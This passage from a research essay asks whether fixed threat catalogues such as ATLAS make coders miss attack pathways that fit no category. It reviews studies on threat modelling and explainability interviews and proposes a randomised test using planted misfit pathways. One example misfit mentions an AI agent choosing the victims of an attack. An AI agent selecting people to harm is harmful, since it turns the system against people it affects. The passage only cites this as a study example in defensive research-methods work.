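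The group's later analysis, covering 15 professionals, had more cautious conclusions. The comparison between non-experts with a catalogue and experts without one was inconclusive, but security experts produced better threats and defences with a catalogue than without. Independent specialists rated the quality of the work, because participants could have inflated a simple count by copying entries. Those ratings measure how relevant and specific a threat is to the system. They don't show whether people with a catalogue were less likely to think of a threat that it lacked.

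A more detailed type of system diagram may also prompt people to think of more attacks. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) reports an experiment in which one group looked for attacks using a standard diagram and another used a new diagram with extra elements for physical devices. Participants found an average of 69 attack scenarios with the new diagram and 45 with the standard one, though individual results with the new diagram ranged from 2 to 182. Both groups had a set of ready-made elements to prompt them, so the experiment tests the effect of a richer set, not the effect of having a set at all.

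The most useful comparison comes from outside security. Klünder (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, studied what employees of a German IT company wanted explained about their personnel software. Nine interviewees saw a taxonomy of five kinds of explanation from the start. Nine others answered freely first, then saw the taxonomy and could add to their answers, so the first and last rows of the table both describe this second group.

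| Interview condition | Distinct needs | Needs per person | Security and privacy | "Feature missing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free answers only | 96 | 10.67 | 0 | 12 |
| Taxonomy from the start | 105 | 11.67 | 3 | 7 |
| Free answers, then taxonomy | 133 | 14.78 | 3 | 16 |

The security and privacy column shows that a list can remind people of a subject they left out. Nobody mentioned security or privacy when answering freely, but the same people named three such needs after seeing the subject on the list.

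The category "Feature missing" is more relevant to gaps. It isn't one of the taxonomy's five original categories, and Klünder seems to have added it when analysing the answers. People who saw the taxonomy first named 7 needs in this category, and people who answered freely named 12. The two focus groups differed in the same direction, with 1 of 23 needs in this category for the group that saw the taxonomy first and 4 of 19 for the group that spoke freely. We would expect this pattern if a list draws attention away from what it leaves out.

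These numbers are small, and one or two talkative people could account for the difference. Klünder reports no significance tests. The large total in the last row may also come simply from giving people a second chance to answer, since they will usually think of something else. The two-stage interviews took about four minutes longer on average. Klünder would have needed another group that got a second chance without the taxonomy to show how much of the increase came from the list. Answering freely produced the most distinct needs per hour of everyone's working time, about 12.7, compared with 11.5 for the two-stage interviews and 10.1 for those with the taxonomy from the start.

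Klünder suggests that showing people a taxonomy too early may limit their creativity, and recommends collecting free answers first. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025), an interview study, describes a similar approach among some researchers who ask people about the threats they face. These researchers often begin with broad questions so that participants can define threats in their own terms, but they also rely on a consistent set of keywords as "entry points". The study doesn't compare the results of different methods.

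This evidence is enough reason for a team still looking for pathways to write them down before opening the catalogue, since changing the order takes almost no extra work. The evidence is weaker for coding, because Klünder's participants were coming up with needs rather than sorting finished descriptions.

### A test for coding

Researchers could answer this question for coding by giving coders some pathways known to fit no category and counting how many of these misfits they report. Sixty pathways, including twelve misfits, would be enough. The share of misfits should be fairly low, because coders who see them often will start to look for them.

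Two kinds of misfit are worth including. In six of the twelve, the main method has no category, and the researchers can create this gap by deleting its entry from the list. In the other six, every step matches an entry, but the pathway has one important feature that the list lacks, such as an AI agent choosing the victims. Three people who know the definitions well should agree on each misfit and write down the missing feature before the test begins. The list should also be short, perhaps thirty techniques from ATLAS, so coders can read all of it. With several hundred entries, it would be hard to tell whether a coder had overlooked the gap or had not finished reading.

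The researchers would then assign coders at random to three groups:

1. Closed list. Coders must choose the nearest category for every pathway.
2. List with "other". Coders may also answer that no category fits.
3. Free description first. Coders write a sentence about what is distinctive in each pathway before they see the list, then code it with the same options as the second group.

The first two groups should write the same sentence after choosing a code. Otherwise the third group might do better only because writing made its members read more carefully.

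The closed-list group can't report a misfit while coding, so its score would be zero however much its members noticed. To make the comparison fair, the researchers should show everyone the titles of all sixty pathways at the end and ask which ones contained something that the list lacks, and what it was. A report counts only if it names the feature that the three specialists wrote down, and whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which group they came from. The researchers also need to count wrong reports about the other 48 pathways, since a coder who reported every pathway would have perfect sensitivity and no specificity.

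Suppose coders in one group report 50 per cent of the misfits on average and coders in another report 70 per cent. With about 24 coders in each group, the researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, if individual scores have a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points and the researchers allow for three comparisons between groups. Detecting a 10-point difference would take more than 90 coders in each group.

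Each of the three views about fixed catalogues predicts a different result. The table assumes that the groups make similar numbers of wrong reports.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| All three groups report most of the misfits | Coding against a fixed catalogue, since the list does little to hide gaps |
| The closed-list group misses many, but the "other" group does as well as the free-description group | Coding against the list first, then building categories from what doesn't fit |
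| Both list groups miss many that the free-description group reports | The critics, since the list affects what coders notice even when they can reject it |
| The free-description group reports fewer than the others | Fixed catalogues again, since reading the definitions first helps people see what is missing |
| All three groups miss most of the misfits | None of the three, since the coders need more knowledge or the write-ups need more detail |

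The researchers should report the two kinds of misfit separately, because the results may differ. A coder with an "other" option will probably notice when a pathway's main method is missing from the list. The coder has much less reason to suspect a misfit when every step of the pathway has a match, so writing the description first is most likely to help in those cases. If it does, a team could keep its fixed catalogue and ask coders to write one sentence about each pathway before they open the catalogue.
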